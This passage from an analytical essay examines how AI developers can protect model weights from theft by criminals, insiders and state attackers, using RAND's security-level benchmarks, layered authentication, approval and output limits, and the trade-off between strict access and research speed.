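At OC3, the estimated chance of bribing or persuading an employee rises to between 60% and 80%. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they work for by inventing an employer and a cause that appeals to the employee, who may never realize she is helping a criminal group.

An OC3 operation can also afford to buy software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about, which RAND priced at $10,000 to $2.5 million each. Attackers often don't need an unknown flaw. In the LastPass breach, the attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer more than two years after a fix had come out. They recorded what the employee typed and used the stolen password to reach sensitive company material. If a security key had also been required, the password alone would not have been enough, but malware on the same computer could have waited for the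 employee to log in.

RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore adds limits on what a logged-in user can do. At least two people must approve each change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 100 run their own code through an interface with limited output.

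In the earlier example of 20 people who each have a 2% chance of being compromised, requiring the executive's approval lowers the chance that an attacker controls a suitable pair from 6.0% to about 0.6%.

Output limits slow a thief even after a successful login. In one of RAND's examples, each of up to 50 accounts may take 1 gigabyte a month out of the system. A compressed or partial copy of a model may still work well, so RAND advises assuming the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their full size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes. Taking that much would require more than eight years with one researcher's login, but only two months with all 50 accounts.

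A compromised identity provider could give an attacker all 50 accounts at once, so the company also needs a limit on their combined output. RAND suggests keeping this output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, but 50 full quotas would exceed that limit 60 times over.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalog of security controls, to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce step by step within six to 12 months. The 2024 benchmarks were explicitly not a standard, so the new framework should give auditors more definite requirements to check. But the number of controls a company has completed is a poor measure of its security, because an attacker may be able to bypass much of the rest through one forgotten login that still accepts text-message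 codes. Companies can issue security keys and turn off weaker logins before they complete the full program.

### Testing RAND's independent layers

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because more capable attackers are likely to know of more unpublished software flaws. It considers layers independent if the security team believes each would stay secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined". Reviewers test each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they treat the security of the whole system as having failed.

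The definition excludes arrangements like Retool's, where an attacker who got through one login could obtain the codes for the next. It also means that factors checked by the same identity provider, such as a password and a security key, count as only one layer, because an attacker who controls the provider needs none of them.

However, the test can miss a shared cause of failure outside the layers. Suppose two gateways protect the weights, and each has its own administrators and passwords. Reviewers give themselves full control of one gateway and find that the other still keeps them out, then repeat the test with the gateways swapped. Both gateways pass, but if they run the same operating system, one flaw in it could let an attacker through both.

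The common-cause formula shows how much shared failures matter. Suppose each layer fails with probability 0.1, and a tenth of that probability comes from an event that defeats all the layers together.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.0100 |

With the shared event, increasing the layers from two to four nearly halves the risk, but increasing them from four to eight hardly changes it. The company would do better to look for the shared event than to build the last four layers. For each pair of layers, reviewers can check whether both could fail because of the same software flaw, supplier, administrator or building.

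The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies this idea to the encrypted links between sites, where it requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. A buyer still has to check that the devices don't contain the same chip or cryptographic code. The draft also limits the bandwidth leaving the isolated areas that hold the weights. This physical limit complements a login well because it holds no matter who has logged in.

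### Leading state groups

An OC4 operation has a hundred specialists and a year to work. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. Security keys still matter, because without them a state can use the same easy phishing as everyone else. Further improvements to the authentication factors achieve less and less, because the attacker can target the researcher's computer, a supplier or the building instead.

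RAND describes how attackers used four previously unknown flaws to spy on staff at Kaspersky, a security company, through their iPhones. If a researcher's passkey is on her phone, an attacker who controls the phone may be able to use it. Physical access makes it easier to take control of a device, and RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control. At SL4, RAND wants staff to use computers with far fewer functions than a standard laptop, and the network to verify each device before admitting it. Phones and other unauthorized devices must be kept away from the network.

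Attackers who compromise a supplier can bypass the customer's login. Storm-0558 forged tokens with a stolen Microsoft key, and the SolarWinds attackers also forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud. A company can defend against this with a separate check at the weight storage that doesn't rely on the identity provider. That check needs its own administrators and its own list of authorized keys, or the attacker can change the list.

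Authentication doesn't stop a burglar who carries a server out of a building, because the burglar never logs in. RAND cites a press report about masked thieves who raided a Chicago data center that housed equipment for multiple companies. Against such a theft, the company depends on guards and on encryption whose keys the thieves can't take with the server.

RAND also requires a waiting period at SL4, such as 24 hours, before a change to the weight interface's code takes effect. Otherwise, an attacker who controls several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight. These measures would burden researchers much more than touching a security key does. RAND expects that popular machine learning software would fail a strict security review because it depends on so many other packages, so a company would have to put great effort into securing it or build its own.

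### Top-priority operations by the most capable states

At OC5, the experts put the chance that an attacker can place a recruit in the company above 80%. The recruit has a genuine account and security key, and may eventually become an approver. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore relies mostly on isolation. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, or inside specialized hardware that can't output them. The benchmark also requires that nobody work with the system alone and that lost keys can't be recovered.

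The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers human logins only briefly. Its chapter on identification and authentication is about a page long, compared with about six for system and communications protection, and its control IA-3 concerns AI accelerators rather than employees. The task force that wrote the standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The task force therefore started with measures that take years, such as buildings and chips, and left most controls from existing high-security standards for later revisions.

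That order makes sense because a company can replace its employees' security keys in weeks. But a developer that treated the draft as a complete list might build shielded rooms and leave a text-message login in place.

The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, and whether long-distance links can withstand state attackers even with several encryption devices in a row. If the links can't, developers might have to give up training one model across distant sites or find very different ways to do it.

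RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design relies on strict separation between systems and on data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is a narrower goal than protecting a research cluster where people change the software every day.

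### Requirements by attacker class

An asterisk in the table marks a requirement inferred from known attacks, and the unmarked requirements come from RAND's 2024 benchmarks. The entries on cost and remaining problems are judgments. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| Attackers | Realistic attacks on the login | Least design that answers them | Cost to researchers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
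| OC1, amateurs | Password guessing, rented relay phishing | Multi-factor login for all sensitive access; security keys for anyone who can reach weights* | Seconds per login | Old services that accept a password alone |
| OC2, lone professionals | Targeted phishing, SIM swapping, repeated push prompts, calls to the help desk | Security keys for all sensitive actions, with frequent reauthentication; no weaker fallback*; recovery in person* | Minutes a day, and a trip to the office after losing both keys | Malware that uses a connected key |
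| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | Bribery, malware on laptops, copied security keys | Two approvers; interfaces that limit copying; two independent layers; approvers with separate managers* | Waiting for approval, and no free access to the weights | Two compromised employees who work together |
| OC4, leading state groups | Forged tokens, unpublished flaws, false certificates, placed recruits | Restricted and verified computers; hardware limits on output; four layers; channel binding for administrators*; a storage check separate from the identity provider* | A second computer and fewer software tools | A flaw that several layers share |
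| OC5, top state operations | Several recruits, tampered hardware, years of preparation | Isolated network; nobody works alone; no key recovery; eight layers; a search for causes that the layers share* | Work in guarded rooms with almost no outside connection | Whether private vetting can work |

A company can apply different rows to different staff. For example, it could use the OC2 design for ordinary staff and the OC4 design for the few administrators who can reach the weights, provided that no ordinary account can change an administrator's access.

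### Whether SL3 is enough against everyone

Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Some evidence supports this view, because states often use simple methods. RAND says attackers got into the Democratic National Committee several times through targeted phishing, and it cites Google Cloud's finding that state actors consistently exploit weak passwords. SL3 would block many such attacks, and its output limits would slow a thief who got past the login.

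But simple methods worked in these cases, so the cases don't show what states could do if those methods failed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Developers of attack tools typically know about an unpublished flaw for about five years before anyone else finds it. RAND lists eight kinds of attack that are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. SL3 would probably stop many state operations, but relying on it would be unwise if a state considers the weights a top priority.

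Other experts claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, but that doesn't seem to make the higher levels useless. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these operations, so forcing a state to use one makes the theft far more expensive. Isolation and output limits can also stretch a theft from hours to months, which gives the company more chances to notice it. Neither group can cite a public test of an SL5 system against a real state operation.

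### Whether strict access is worth the lost speed

At SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others considered ineffective and seriously disruptive.

The disagreement depends on how much a measure slows research, how much it reduces the risk of theft, and how much of the company's lead a theft would erase. Suppose a measure slows research by 3%, or about 15 minutes in an eight-hour day, and lowers the annual chance of theft by five percentage points. By a rough calculation, the measure is worthwhile to the company if a theft would erase more than 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6 years, or about seven months, of its lead over competitors. A company that is only three months ahead might reasonably refuse.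 But if the measure affects only a tenth of the researchers and slows the company's research by 0.3%, the threshold falls to about three weeks.

The case for strict access controls is much stronger if a company can confine the resulting delays to a few people. RAND thinks better interfaces to the weights would make this possible. Protecting research ideas delays more people, because the ideas circulate much more widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting these ideas is compartmentalization, which restricts each person to the information needed for their work. This conflicts with the open discussion that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve so they can attract staff and encourage breakthroughs, according to The Indian Express.

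Delaying security improvements can also disrupt other work later. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter quoted in a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. The move presumably took those engineers away from other work, and the company might have avoided some of that disruption by acting on earlier warnings.

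The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company, such as the victims of someone who misuses a stolen model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created these regimes believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. But Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm US competitiveness. Of the four approaches they compare, government-enforced standards offer the most security and impose the heaviest burden.

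### What developers say and what outsiders have found

OpenAI has described a central identity system with temporary permissions for researchers, and Anthropic has described two-party authorization for access to weights. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three unnamed people familiar with its practices said these reviews weren't regular before.

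Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as did a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Their involvement shows that people at these companies take state attackers seriously, but it doesn't show how employees log in. According to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to independent checks, although the public accounts come largely from the intruders and the companies. OpenAI thanked the Hacktron researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Anthropic's account of the Cathedral Systems break-in is much milder than Cathedral's own. The Indian Express doesn't say which authentication factors either group encountered, so we can't tell from its account whether security keys failed or the intruders bypassed them. At Google,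 DeepMind's parent company, an employee committed the known theft of AI secrets, and stronger login factors would have done little to prevent it.

RAND's SL3 benchmark describes a more informative test, in which the developer hires an elite outside team, gives it employee credentials and the system's code, and asks it to pay special attention to the weight interface and its authentication. The developer could publish the main results without revealing exploitable details. It could state whether every route to the weights requires a security key, how many people can copy them, and whether the team got a key replaced over the phone.
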